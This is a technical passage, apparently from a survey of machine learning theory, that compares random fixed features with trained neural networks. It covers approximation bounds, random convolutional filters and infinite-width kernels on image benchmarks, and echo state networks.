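Barron (1993) compared fixed and adjustable units in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*. The paper considers functions f whose Fourier transform F satisfies ∫ ‖w‖ |F(w)| dw ≤ C, which limits how much f oscillates. For every such function, some network with D sigmoid units, all with adjustable weights, has a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/D on a ball of radius r. The 1/D rate doesn't depend on the input dimension.

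With D fixed functions and an adjustable readout, however, the worst-case squared error over the class can't shrink faster than order 1/D^(2/d), even with the best choice of the D functions. Halving the error bound takes twice as many adjustable units, but 2^(d/2) times as many fixed ones. That is 32 times as many for d = 10 and about 10¹⁵ times as many for d = 100, so the separation is exponential in d. The lower bound uses an idea similar to step 2 above: there are exponentially many mutually orthogonal waves with the same size of frequency, and a smaller basis can't approximate all of them well.

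Unlike the single-neuron theorem, Barron's result concerns the worst function in a large class and shows only that good adjustable units exist. A particular function may still be easy for a particular fixed basis, and Barron noted that nobody had an algorithm that provably found good units in polynomial time. Wojtowytsch and E proved that training can be slow for some functions outside Barron's kind of class whose only smoothness is bounded slopes. On these functions, the error of a trained two-layer network falls no faster than about t^(−4/(d−2)) in training time t. For d = 30 this rate is t^(−1/7), so halving the error takes at least about 128 times as much training time.

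Barron's proof of the upper bound averages randomly drawn units, much like Igelnik and Pao's, but it draws them from a distribution tailored to the target, whereas the units in a random layer are drawn without using information about the target.

### Parities and Gaussian clouds

*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) proved a similar separation for classification. Each input has d bits with values ±1 (up to scaling), and its label is the product of k of those bits, for some odd k ≥ 3. Half of the examples are uniformly random. In the other half, the k relevant bits all agree, so each equals the label.

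Take any N fixed features with values between −1 and 1, random or not, and a readout of length at most B. If k ≤ d/16, then for some choice of the relevant bits the hinge loss is at least

1/2 − √N × B/(2ᵏ√2).

A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. For k = 30, a loss below 1/4 requires √N × B to be at least 380 million, so even with a million features, the readout would need a norm of at least 380,000. This lower bound on √N × B grows exponentially with k.

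A two-layer network learns the same labels by gradient descent, and most of the learning happens in the first step. The weights on the relevant bits receive a large gradient because the second half of the data makes those bits correlated with the label. The irrelevant bits are uncorrelated with the label, so their weights receive almost no gradient. After this step, some units compute a function of only the sum of the relevant bits. Parity depends only on that sum, and the readout can compute it by combining these units, much as the Gamba perceptron computes parity from counts.

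The upper bound is useful only for very large inputs. For q pairs of hidden units, it includes error terms of order k⁸/√q and qk/√d. Ignoring constants, both are small only when q exceeds k¹⁶ and d exceeds k³⁴, which is more than 10¹⁶ input bits for k = 3. Daniely and Malach also assume that the gradient averages over the whole distribution rather than a finite sample.

Their lower bound is for the hinge loss, and the one for a single neuron is for squared error. A random feature model might have a high loss and still get most labels right. Kamath and colleagues note that proving an equally strong bound on the share of wrong labels with their technique would resolve a long-standing question in circuit complexity.

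The gap is smaller, only polynomial, for a noisy version of XOR. Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, drew inputs from four Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. The centres form an XOR pattern in the first two coordinates, and every coordinate carries equal noise. A network with four ReLU units, trained on a number of examples proportional to d, came close to the error of an ideal classifier that knows the four centres. Random features and kernels need on the order of d² examples just to beat guessing, and a random layer also needs on the order of d² units. For d = 1,000, that is roughly a million of each, against some thousands of examples for the small network. The d² requirement matches the rule for inputs on a sphere from the previous section, because the XOR label depends on the product of two coordinates, a quadratic function. Daniely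 and Malach also count two other early comparisons as polynomial separations, one for targets that resemble residual networks and one for networks with quadratic activations.

### What one gradient step adds to the weights

In all these examples the trained network does better because its hidden weights come to contain information about the target. Much of this learning can happen in a single gradient step if the step is large.

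Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, studied targets of the form y = g(θ · x), where θ is an unknown unit vector, x is Gaussian and g is a nonlinear function. They start with random hidden weights W, update them with one gradient step on n₀ examples, and then fit the readout by ridge regression on fresh examples. The numbers of examples and hidden units grow in proportion to the input dimension d. In this setting, a random feature model without the gradient step can fit only the linear part of the target, and the rest acts like noise.

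The step changes the weights to

W + Δ + (a matrix of rank one),

where Δ behaves like more random weights. The rank-one matrix adds a multiple of one shared vector v to every unit's weights. Its origin is simple. At the start the network's output is small, so the error on each example is close to the label y, and the main part of every unit's gradient is proportional to the average of y x over the examples. For Gaussian inputs this average points along θ, plus sampling noise. The step therefore adds an estimate of the target's direction.

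Cui and colleagues give the quality of this estimate. For large d, the cosine between v and θ is

h₁/√(h₁² + h₂d/n₀), with h₁ = E[z g(z)] and h₂ = E[g(z)²] for a standard Gaussian z.

If g is a ReLU, both h₁ and h₂ are 1/2, and the formula simplifies to 1/√(1 + 2d/n₀). With d = 100, a step on 250 examples gives a cosine of about 0.75, and a step on 1,000 examples gives 0.91. A random layer would need at least hundreds of thousands of units before we could expect one of them to have a cosine of 0.5.

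After the step, the model can fit nonlinear functions of v · x, but still only linear functions of the other directions. In one simulation with 2,000 inputs, 2,000 units and tanh for both g and the activation, the random feature model learned a straight line along θ. Taking a step on 5,000 examples and then fitting the readout on 4,000 gave a curve close to tanh.

This works fully only if the learning rate grows in proportion to d. If the rate doesn't grow with d, the network still behaves like a linear model after a few steps. One step also finds at most one direction, even if the target depends on several, and it may find none. For example, if g(z) = z², then h₁ is zero, so the cosine is zero and the step adds no information about θ.

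XOR poses the same difficulty, since the average of y x is zero there too, but ReLU units avoid it because each one receives gradient only from the inputs that activate it. These are roughly half of the inputs, and the average over them is not zero. *Random Feature Amplification* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2023) analyses four tight clusters in an XOR arrangement, with centres μ₁ and −μ₁ for one class and μ₂ and −μ₂ for the other. At the start, a typical unit has a cosine of order 1/√d with the centres. One large step raises this to a constant that doesn't depend on d. A unit that starts slightly aligned with μ₁ and has a positive readout weight is pushed further towards μ₁, so training amplifies small alignments that arose by chance. Further steps refine the directions. The theorem covers networks whose width doesn't grow with d, and it still holds when a small constant fraction of the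 training labels are flipped.

The random starting weights matter in this account too, because they supply small preferences that training amplifies and that stay small if the weights are fixed.

### Training only some of the units

A network doesn't have to train all of its hidden units to benefit. He, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, analysed two-layer networks in which a share P of the m hidden units is trainable and the rest stay random. The readout is always trainable. Their bound on the squared error is proportional to

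((P/κ₁ + (1 − P)/κ₀) × m/log m)^(−α),

leaving out the dependence on the failure probability. The mismatch constants κ₁ and κ₀ measure how badly the trainable and the random units sample the weights that matter most for the target class. A constant of 1 is ideal. In effect, each random unit counts as κ₁/κ₀ of a trainable one.

They worked this out for ReLU units with biases and inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions. A number τ ≥ 1, the initialization scale, multiplies the random biases before each unit's weights and bias are rescaled to a total length of 1. With large τ, most units have a bias longer than their weight vector. On the unit sphere such a unit is always on, and so linear, or always off. In this setting

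κ₀ = 4√2 × τ(d + 1)/d and α = (d + 2)/(d − 1), with κ₁ = 1.

For d = 5 and τ = 10, κ₀ is 5.657 × 10 × 1.2, or about 67.9, and α is 7/4. The share needed for 90% of the gain then follows in three steps:

1. Scale the bound so that it equals 1 when no hidden unit is trainable. It is then (1 + 66.9P)^(−7/4), and at P = 1 it equals 67.9^(−7/4), or 0.0006.
2. Ninety percent of the improvement from 1 to 0.0006 brings the bound down to 0.1006.
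3. Solving (1 + 66.9P)^(−7/4) = 0.1006 gives 1 + 66.9P = 3.716, so P = 0.0406, or about 4.1%.

In a layer of 64 units, that is three units. Even with 90% of the gain, the bound is 0.1006, about 160 times the bound for a fully trained layer.

The 4.1% also depends on a loose upper bound for the mismatch. The paper proves that the true mismatch for small errors lies between about 17 and 34 in this example, then doubles the upper end for convenience. The same formula gives 8% with 34 and 16% with 17. If the random units already suit the target (τ = 1), there is no shortcut, and the formula requires 38% of the units for d = 5 and 56% for d = 20.

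For their bound, He and colleagues draw the trainable units from the distribution that best suits the target class and then fit the readout. This shows that good values for the trainable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them, and they leave that question to future work.

Their experiments show a similar pattern in the training error. They fitted three functions of one or two variables with networks of up to 15 layers, repeating each run from 21 random starts. In networks with four hidden layers of 64 units and a smooth activation (GELU), training two units per layer achieved 98% of the possible reduction in error on the easiest function. On a rapidly oscillating function it achieved 74%, which left the error about 230 times that of the fully trained network. In networks with 32 trainable units in each hidden layer, adding 224 random units per layer cut the training error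 by 94%, but this also added trainable weights, because the trainable units in the next layer and the readout receive more inputs.

### Targets that random features learn well

Despite the exponential lower bounds, random features can learn low-degree polynomials with a polynomial number of units, and a low-degree polynomial can approximate a single ReLU unit quite well. The table gives the share of variance that the best polynomial of each degree leaves unexplained for a ReLU unit without a bias, on Gaussian inputs with d = 100. The last column gives the number of independent polynomials up to that degree, which is the minimum number of features needed to fit all of them.

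| Degree | Variance missed | Independent polynomials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 101 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 5,151 |
| 4 | 1.4% | 4.6 million |
| 6 | 0.8% | 1.7 billion |

At the quadratic stage, a random layer with on the order of d² features can therefore capture about 97% of the variance. Cutting the missed share from 3.3% to 0.8% takes hundreds of thousands of times as many features. Because the ReLU has a kink, the missed share falls slowly as the degree rises, so the lower bound's accuracy of one part in seven million is far out of reach.

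In the same paper, Yehudai and Shamir also proved that, for a smooth activation, a wide network trained by stochastic gradient descent does nearly as well as the best polynomial of degree k with bounded coefficients. The proof shows that the network does nearly as well as a random feature model built from its own starting weights. The required width is polynomial in d for any fixed k, but it contains the factor (12d)^(12k²), which is about 10¹⁴⁸ for d = 100 and k = 2. The theorem shows how the required width scales but is no guide to practical widths.

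Smoothness helps too, but more is needed as the dimension grows. Barron notes that classical fixed bases reach his 1/D rate for functions with square-integrable derivatives up to order d/2, which is 2 for d = 4 and 50 for d = 100. Similarly, the result that about √n log n random features match kernel ridge regression applies only to targets that suit the kernel.

Most of the difficulty disappears when the inputs are low-dimensional. If the data vary in only three dimensions, a few dozen random units include several that point in roughly the right direction. A target can still be hard to learn with random features if the input is high-dimensional, even when the target depends on only a few input directions, as a single neuron does.

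Drawing features at random can work better than fixing them in advance. Kamath and colleagues describe a set of 2^d classification rules on d bits. Representing all of these rules exactly with a linear readout of fixed features requires a number of features exponential in a power of d. If the features are drawn at random and an error of ε is allowed, about d⁴/ε features are enough for any input distribution. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) lists as an open problem whether this gap can be infinite.

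## Image recognition with random filters and infinitely wide networks

The lower bounds for a single neuron assume inputs without any structure. In images, however, neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same object, and shifting an object a few pixels doesn't change what it is. A designer can build both facts into a random layer before drawing any weights.

### Filters and pooling

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights, say 9 × 9. At every position in an image, the network multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. The sums form a new image, called a feature map, with large values where the picture matches the filter. The filter has 81 weights however large the image is, and when the image shifts, the map shifts with it. Pooling then replaces each neighbourhood of the map with one number, such as its average or largest value, so small movements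 hardly change the result. *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2010) describes a typical convolutional network as one to three stages of filters, nonlinearity and pooling, followed by a classifier. Backpropagation normally trains both the filters and the classifier, but in the random version it trains only the classifier.

### Caltech-101 in 2009

In 2009, Kevin Jarrett, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Yann LeCun of New York University tested random filters on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object plus a background class. They trained on 30 images per class. Their network had two stages, with 64 filters in the first and 4,096 in the second, followed by a logistic regression on 4,096 features.

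They varied what happened after the filters. Every version applied a tanh and ended each stage with pooling. Some versions also took the absolute value of each response, and some applied local contrast normalization, which subtracts the average of a response's neighbourhood and divides by the neighbourhood's spread. The lecture slides *Neural networks* reproduce the results, as percentages of test images recognized:

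| Operations after the tanh | Random filters | Trained filters |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling only | 8.8 | 29.7 |
| Normalization, average pooling | 19.6 | 31.0 |
| Absolute value, average pooling | 33.7 | 59.5 |
| Normalization, maximum pooling | 37.6 | 60.0 |
| Absolute value, normalization, average pooling | 62.9 | 64.7 |

With random filters, accuracy varies by 54 percentage points depending on the choice of operations. Training the filters raises accuracy by 21 points in the simplest network and by less than 2 in the best one.

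The table also shows that an ordinary trained convolutional network did poorly on this dataset mostly because of the missing operations. Slides by LeCun (2009), *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies*, give 29.0% for such a network, against 64.6% for a system built on hand-designed features. The usual explanation was that the network had too many weights for so few images, but the trained network in the last row has just as many filter weights as the one in the first row and gets 64.7%. A two-stage version with hand-designed filters, using striped filters in the first stage and templates in the second, got 55.8%, well below random filters.

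Training the filters added so little because the training set was small. It had only 3,060 images, while the filters contain about 337,000 weights (4,160 filters of 81 weights each) and the readout about 418,000. Since there were fewer images than the 4,096 features, by Cover's count a linear readout can fit any labels if the features are in general position. Training the filters could therefore only improve predictions on new images, and 3,060 images provide little information for setting 337,000 weights.

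### What a pooled random filter responds to

In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) explained why an untrained filter can produce useful output by analyzing a slightly simpler unit, which squares the filter's responses and adds them up over a region.

For example, suppose a filter with two random weights, 1 and −2, slides over a one-dimensional image of four pixels. The filter wraps around at the edge, so it has four positions.

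- The constant image (½, ½, ½, ½) gives −½ at every position, and the squares add up to 1.
- The alternating image (½, −½, ½, −½) gives 1.5, −1.5, 1.5 and −1.5, and the squares add up to 9.
- Shifting the alternating image by one pixel only flips the signs of the responses, so the total is still 9.

The general rule comes from the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. The pooled response is a weighted sum of the image's power at each frequency, and each weight is the filter's own power at that frequency. Shifting the image changes the phases of its waves but not their power. So whatever the filter's weights are, the unit is selective for certain frequencies and its response does not depend on position. Saxe and colleagues proved that among all images of a given size, the unit responds most strongly to a single wave at the filter's strongest frequency, which in two dimensions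 is a pattern of stripes at one angle. Jarrett and his co-authors had already searched numerically for the inputs that excite random units most and found faint, noisy stripes much like those that most excite trained units.

The same example explains the first row of the table. Without the squaring, the four responses to the alternating image add up to zero. Average pooling discards all but the slowest variations in brightness unless an earlier step removes the signs.

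The theory is weaker than it seems. Real filters don't wrap around, and without wrapping, Saxe and colleagues prove only that a wave comes within 4k³‖f‖²/n of the strongest response, for a k × k filter f and an n × n region. No response to an image of norm one can exceed k²‖f‖², so the bound is trivial unless n is more than 4k. For 6 × 6 filters, the region must be over 24 pixels wide, but their illustration uses 20. The paper's pictures of near-perfect stripes are better evidence than the theorem.

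Their control experiment also suggests that convolution explains only part of the networks' performance. They gave each position its own random filter, so the argument about shifts no longer applied. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 points on NORB, a dataset of photographed toys, and by 1.5 points on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. On greyscale CIFAR-10, a linear classifier reached 28.2% accuracy with raw pixels and 53.2% with features from the best random network. Most of that gain must come from the nonlinear expansion, which the versions without convolution also had.

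### When training the filters starts to pay

Saxe and colleagues compared 11 network designs with random and with trained weights. Training improved every design, and the best trained network reached 59.5% accuracy on greyscale CIFAR-10, against 53.2% for the best random one. They stopped the final training after 80 iterations to save time, so the true gap may be larger. Still, many trained networks scored lower than random networks with a better design.

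That gave them a fast way to choose a design. On CIFAR-10, scoring one candidate took 28.1 hours with training and 1 hour without. Although the random networks were far less accurate than the trained ones, their scores tracked the trained scores well enough that, on both datasets, the design that did best with training was among the three that did best with random weights. They then used random weights to choose the first layer of a larger network, which reached 73.1% on CIFAR-10 after training, up from 70.6% with hand-picked settings.

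Jarrett and his co-authors varied the number of training images on NORB. With a few dozen images per class, random filters did about as well as trained ones. With more data, the error with random filters stayed high, while the trained network's error kept falling, to 5.6% at 4,860 images per class. The researchers concluded that random filters do well only on very small training sets.

That conclusion mixes two effects, because the NORB network was much smaller than the Caltech one. Its second stage had 24 feature maps, which leaves about 860 features after pooling. That is enough for 100 images but very few for 24,300. Saxe and colleagues later got 95.2% on NORB with random filters and 48 feature maps in a single layer, better than the 94.4% of the trained network from 2009. A similar design with trained filters reached 96.1%. So the untrained network probably did poorly on NORB partly because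 it had too few features.

The results also depended on the dataset. Jarrett and his co-authors note that many Caltech-101 objects have a distinctive texture and appear in few poses. A unit that responds to stripes of a certain width and angle wherever they appear is close to a texture detector. NORB shows the same toys from 18 directions and 9 heights under 6 kinds of lighting, so recognizing them takes more than texture.

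Filters trained on other datasets soon outperformed random filters, even on small datasets. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) reported that a network trained on ImageNet beat the best published results on Caltech-101 after only its final classifier was retrained. The other layers were frozen, but their weights had been learned on ImageNet rather than set at random.

### Infinitely many random filters

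An infinitely wide network has no shortage of random features. The width of a convolutional layer is its number of filters. As that number grows, the inner product of two images' random features converges to a fixed value, just as the inner product of random Fourier features converges to the Gaussian kernel. For many networks, a formula gives this limit directly, so kernel regression can fit the model with infinitely many random filters exactly.

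For one hidden layer of ReLU units and two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, the limit is

K(θ) = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π,

scaled so that identical inputs score 1. A deeper network repeats the step, with K(θ) as the cosine of the angle that enters the next layer. Convolutional networks need the same calculation for every pair of positions in the two images, which makes their kernels expensive.

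This kernel describes a network in which only the readout learns. The neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and co-authors introduced in 2018, describes one in which every weight learns but none moves far. If the weights change very little, the change in the output is close to a sum over all weights, each weight's change multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to that weight at the random start. That is a linear model again, and its features are the slopes. In a two-layer network the slope for readout weight aⱼ is the ordinary random feature s(wⱼ · x). The slope for the hidden weights wⱼ is aⱼ s′(wⱼ · x) x, which for a ReLU is the input itself, switched on or off by the unit and multiplied by aⱼ. Adding up both kinds gives

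T(θ) = K(θ) + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

Identical inputs score 2 under the tangent kernel, so its scores are halved here for comparison with the readout-only kernel. Inputs 10 degrees apart then score 0.958 under the tangent kernel and 0.985 under the readout-only kernel, and inputs 60 degrees apart score 0.471 and 0.609. The tangent kernel separates nearby inputs more sharply, so it can fit rougher functions. Both kernels are fixed before training starts, and neither includes feature learning.

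Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved that a wide enough ReLU network with a scaled-down output, trained to convergence, makes nearly the same predictions as kernel regression with the tangent kernel. The width needed for the proof is far larger than in practice. Their theorem assumes a width of order L⁶/ε⁴ to keep the inner products of the network's gradients within a small error of their infinite-width values, where L is the number of hidden layers and ε sets the accuracy. For ten layers and ε = 0.1, this is 10¹⁰ units per layer, before constants and logarithms.

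### CIFAR-10 with kernels and trained networks

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 × 32 pixels. These are the main results for infinitely wide convolutional networks, next to finite trained networks of the same type, in percent correct:

| Year | Kernel | Training images | Kernel accuracy | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Arora and colleagues, 11 layers | originals | 77.4 | 82.9 |
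| 2020 | Shankar and colleagues, 10 layers | originals and mirror images | 89.8 | 96.0 |
| 2023 | Adlam and colleagues, 10 layers | 1 million altered copies | 91.2 | 96.0 |

The 2019 kernel, a tangent kernel, beat the previous best fixed kernel by 10 percentage points. To make the comparison with networks fair, Arora and colleagues trained the networks without the usual aids, such as altered copies of the images and batch normalization. With pooling over the whole image, their shallowest networks, which had three layers, scored 63.8% against the kernel's 70.5%, but the networks did better than the kernels from four layers on.

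The best kernel in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (Shankar et al., 2020) corresponds to training only the readout, hence the paper's title. It beat the 2019 tangent kernel by 12 points, mostly because of a better network design and partly because of the mirror images. The architecture seems to matter more than which weights are trained, much as it did on Caltech-101.

Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, then used random crops, flips and changes of colour or contrast to make the training set 20 times as large. This lowered the error from Shankar's 10.2% to 8.8%, but required a kernel matrix with 100 times as many entries. A network trained by gradient descent can use newly altered images in every pass over the data without storing a kernel matrix.

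An error of 8.8% on CIFAR-10 is about what the best trained networks achieved in 2013. Trained networks had reached about 1.5% by 2018, and in 2020 a vision transformer pretrained on some 300 million other images reached 0.5%, leaving little room for improvement on the benchmark.

### Too few features or untrained features

The kernel results split the gap between a finite random network and a trained one into two parts. The difference between the finite random network and the infinite one is the loss from having too few features, and the rest of the gap is the loss from keeping the features fixed.

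*Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018) tested ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, with random weights everywhere except the final layer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was below the 53.2% that Saxe's group had reported. The paper suggests that the earlier work may have trained more than the last layer, but Saxe and colleagues describe fitting only a linear classifier to the random features. A likelier reason is that ResNet18 passes just 512 features to its last layer. Random networks of this sort get nearly half of the images wrong, or more, compared with 9% to 23% for the infinite kernels and 4% to 17% for the matching trained networks. The designs differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the random network's errors come from having too few features or an unsuitable design.

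Arora and colleagues found that replacing the exact tangent kernel with random features from a 128-channel network could lower accuracy by 5 points on the two-class task of telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011) similarly reported that, when filters are learned without labels, the number of hidden units may matter more than the learning algorithm or the depth.

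Under the √n log n rule from the theory of random features, about 18,000 features should be enough for 1.6 million images, ignoring constants. Adlam and colleagues tried similar approximations, which replace the full matrix with one of lower rank, and even at rank 50,000 they were clearly less accurate than the exact solution. The rule guarantees only a worst-case rate, and the eigenvalues of these kernels fall off slowly, over several orders of magnitude, so an accurate fit may need many weak components.

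What remains after that is the price of fixed features, and it depends on the architecture. Adlam and colleagues list results for networks trained on altered copies of the images, next to kernels that averaged over such copies:

| Network type | Kernel | Trained, small steps | Trained, large steps and a weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 62.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 73.2 | 83.9 | 85.6 |
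| Convolutional, pooling over the whole image | 84.8 | 84.4 | 86.7 |

Without pooling, the kernel trails by more than 10 points. With pooling, it ties with the network trained with small steps. The trained network can apparently learn some of the insensitivity to position that pooling would have provided, but a fixed kernel can't. Similarly, training helped the worst-designed networks most in the 2009 table. The last column shows that large steps also improve the trained network. They move the weights further from their starting values, and so further from what the tangent kernel describes.

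### What ten times more data does

In many experiments, the error falls roughly as n^(−α), where n is the number of training examples. Each tenfold increase in data then multiplies the error by about 10^(−α), so a method with a larger α keeps reducing its error by a larger factor as the data grows.

Arora and colleagues fitted their kernels to 2,000 images as well as to all 50,000, which allows a rough estimate of α. With the larger set, the error rate of the 11-layer kernel with pooling over the whole image fell from 48.1% to 22.6%, so α is about 0.23, and ten times more data would remove about 42% of its errors. Without pooling, the error rate fell from 56.6% to 34.1%, so α is about 0.16, and ten times more data would remove about 30% of the errors. Two points don't establish a power law, but Adlam and colleagues measured the squared error of three kernels on up to 5 million images and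 found steady power laws over four to five orders of magnitude, with larger exponents for the more elaborate kernels.

They got that many images from CIFAR-5m, a set of samples from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The convolutional kernel without pooling needed 5 million generated images to reach 83.4% on the real test set, while the trained network in the table above reached 83.9% with the 50,000 originals and their altered copies. For fully connected networks, the kernel used 2 million images to reach 69.9%, against 69.4% for the better trained network. Generated images are less useful for training than real ones, so the ratios of 100 and 40 in the number of images overstate how much more data the kernels need, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

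Nikhil Vyas, Yamini Bansal and Preetum Nakkiran compared the slopes in a 2022 paper on the limits of the tangent kernel. On realistic image tasks, finite trained networks had significantly steeper slopes than both the infinite-width tangent kernel and the kernel computed from the actual network at its random start. They also computed the tangent kernel of a network already trained on a fixed number of examples. Its slope was still shallower than that of the trained networks, which suggests that a network keeps improving its features as it gets more data.

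The difference compounds. If a trained network and a kernel have the same error now, and the network's exponent is larger by the amount on the left, the network's error as a share of the kernel's becomes:

| Difference in α | After 10 times more data | After 100 times more data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 25% |

A kernel with α = 0.23 would need about 70 times more images to match the improvement a network with α = 0.43 gets from 10 times more. The kernel does keep improving with more data, though less per example than the network, whereas a small random layer stops improving once its number of features limits it.

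Kernels compare better with trained networks on problems where people have put less effort into designing the networks. Adlam and colleagues predicted how mutations affect a virus protein used in gene therapy, with 82,000 to 284,000 examples. Their kernel beat the best earlier results on three of six ways of splitting the data and fell slightly short on the other three. In one of the three wins, its rank correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.48 for the best earlier result. They tuned the kernel on only 2,000 training examples.

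### ImageNet

Exact kernels haven't been used on full ImageNet because computing them would take too long. The 10-layer kernel for CIFAR-10 takes around 300 GPU hours to compute, while a Gaussian kernel takes less than a minute. ImageNet's 1.2 million images make 400 times as many pairs as CIFAR-10's 60,000. Computation per pair grows with the square of the number of pixels, so each pair takes 2,401 times as much work at the usual 224 × 224 pixels. The ImageNet kernel would therefore take roughly 290 million GPU hours, or 33,000 years on one GPU.

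Adlam and colleagues tested their kernel on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes. The kernel classified 44.7% of images correctly, and they quote 43.1% for a trained ResNet18 and 45.4% for another trained network. Both networks were trained without data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), although networks are normally trained with it.

Finite random layers do badly on the full ImageNet dataset. As a baseline for their 2016 work on learning without labels, Richard Zhang, Phillip Isola and Alexei Efros fitted linear classifiers to the layers of a frozen random AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The second of the five layers did best, with about 17% accuracy, and accuracy then fell with each layer to about 14% at the fifth. Guessing gives 0.1%, so the random features do carry information about the classes. When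 the network was trained on ImageNet labels, accuracy rose with each layer, from 19% at the first to 50% at the fifth.

### Training only the normalization, or only choosing weights

Two methods leave every random weight at its starting value and still adapt the features.

Batch normalization rescales each feature map to mean zero and variance one over a batch of images, then multiplies it by one trained number and adds another. Jonathan Frankle, David Schwab and Ari Morcos trained only those two numbers per map and left all other weights at their random initial values. Very deep residual networks trained this way reached 82% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the right answer was among the network's top five guesses 32% of the time, compared with over 90% for ordinary trained networks. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights elsewhere in the network did far worse. The multiplier sets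 how much a random feature counts, and the added number moves the point where the next ReLU switches on, much like the trained scale and offset in Alpaydin's half units. About a third of the multipliers ended up near zero, effectively deleting those features.

The other method deletes individual weights. Hattie Zhou and co-authors showed in 2019 that a well-chosen mask, which keeps some random weights and sets the others to zero, gives an otherwise untrained network 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10. Vivek Ramanujan and co-authors improved the search for masks in 2020. They gave each weight a score, ran the network with only the top-scoring weights in each layer, and used gradients to adjust the scores while the weights stayed fixed. One subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, at about 73% accuracy.

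Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, summarize this work as finding subnetworks comparable to the trained full network. That is too generous for the ImageNet result, where the subnetwork matches a trained ResNet-34, which is smaller and less accurate than a trained Wide ResNet-50. It would also be a stretch to call the result untrained. The weights keep their random values, but choosing which 30% of about 69 million to use can encode some 60 million bits of information about the task.

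Results on images support LeCun's 2015 forecast about both ImageNet and simple problems with little labelled data. He had already seen random filters do well with few labels, and wrote in his 2009 slides that they "work amazingly well with normalization". The 2020 ImageNet result doesn't contradict him, because it took a search over every weight in the network to match a trained network that was already five years old.

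## Echo state networks and the forecasting of chaotic systems

A convolutional design builds the layout of images into a random network. Sequences such as weather records or sentences need something else, a memory of earlier inputs. A recurrent network has one because its hidden layer receives its own previous output along with each new input:

r(t+1) = tanh(A r(t) + B u(t))

Here u(t) is the input at step t, and the state r(t) is the vector of outputs of the N hidden units. The matrix A contains the weights between hidden units, and B contains the weights from the input. The readout uses r(t) as its features.

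### Why the recurrent weights are hard to train

The usual training method, backpropagation through time, treats 100 steps of a sequence as a network of 100 layers that share the same weights. Working back from the final error, the chain rule multiplies the gradient at each layer by the recurrent weights and the slopes of the tanh. With a single unit and slopes near 1, a recurrent weight of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to 0.00003 of its size after 100 steps, and a weight of 1.1 enlarges it almost 14,000 times. The shrunken gradient gives training almost no information about how an early input affected a late error, while the enlarged one makes the weight updates extremely large.

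Vlachas, Pathak and colleagues (2019), in *Backpropagation Algorithms and Reservoir Computing in Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain that the programmer must also choose how many steps the gradient travels back. With too few steps, the network misses long dependencies, but adding steps makes training much slower. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) reduce the shrinking of the gradient with trained gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state carries over, but they still need backpropagation through time.

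### Leaving the recurrent weights random

Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, avoided the problem by keeping A and B random and training only the readout:

1. Draw a sparse random matrix A and rescale it, then draw B.
2. Run the training sequence through the network from any starting state and record every r(t).
3. Discard the first part of the recording, which still depends on the starting state.
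4. Fit the readout to the remaining states by least squares, usually with a ridge penalty.

Each time step supplies one row of the feature matrix H. Training the readout doesn't change the recorded states, so it doesn't require backpropagation through time.

In Jaeger's first example, 100 units with 5% of the possible connections received the wave sin(t/5) and had to output ½ sin⁷(t/5). He ran 300 steps, discarded 100 and fitted the rest. The mean squared error on new data was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The target depends only on the current input, so the example tests the variety of the features more than the network's memory.

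Wolfgang Maass, Thomas Natschläger and Henry Markram developed the same idea independently and published it in 2002 as the liquid state machine, a model of brain tissue whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Dean Buonomano had trained an output layer on a random network of such neurons some years earlier. The collective name, reservoir computing, comes from Jaeger's description of the random network as a "reservoir" of varied signals that the output weights draw on.

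### When the starting state stops mattering

A network has the echo state property if the history of inputs alone determines its state. Two copies that start in different states will converge if they receive the same inputs. Without this property, the readout could depend on the network's initial state.

Jaeger proved a condition that guarantees the echo state property. The slope of tanh is never above 1, so one step multiplies the distance between two states that receive the same input by at most the largest singular value of the recurrent weight matrix A. If that value is below 1, the distance shrinks to zero for any input sequence.

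The echo state property fails if the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is above 1 and the input can stay at zero. With zero input, a network that starts at exactly zero stays there, but one that starts slightly off zero moves away, so the same inputs allow different states.

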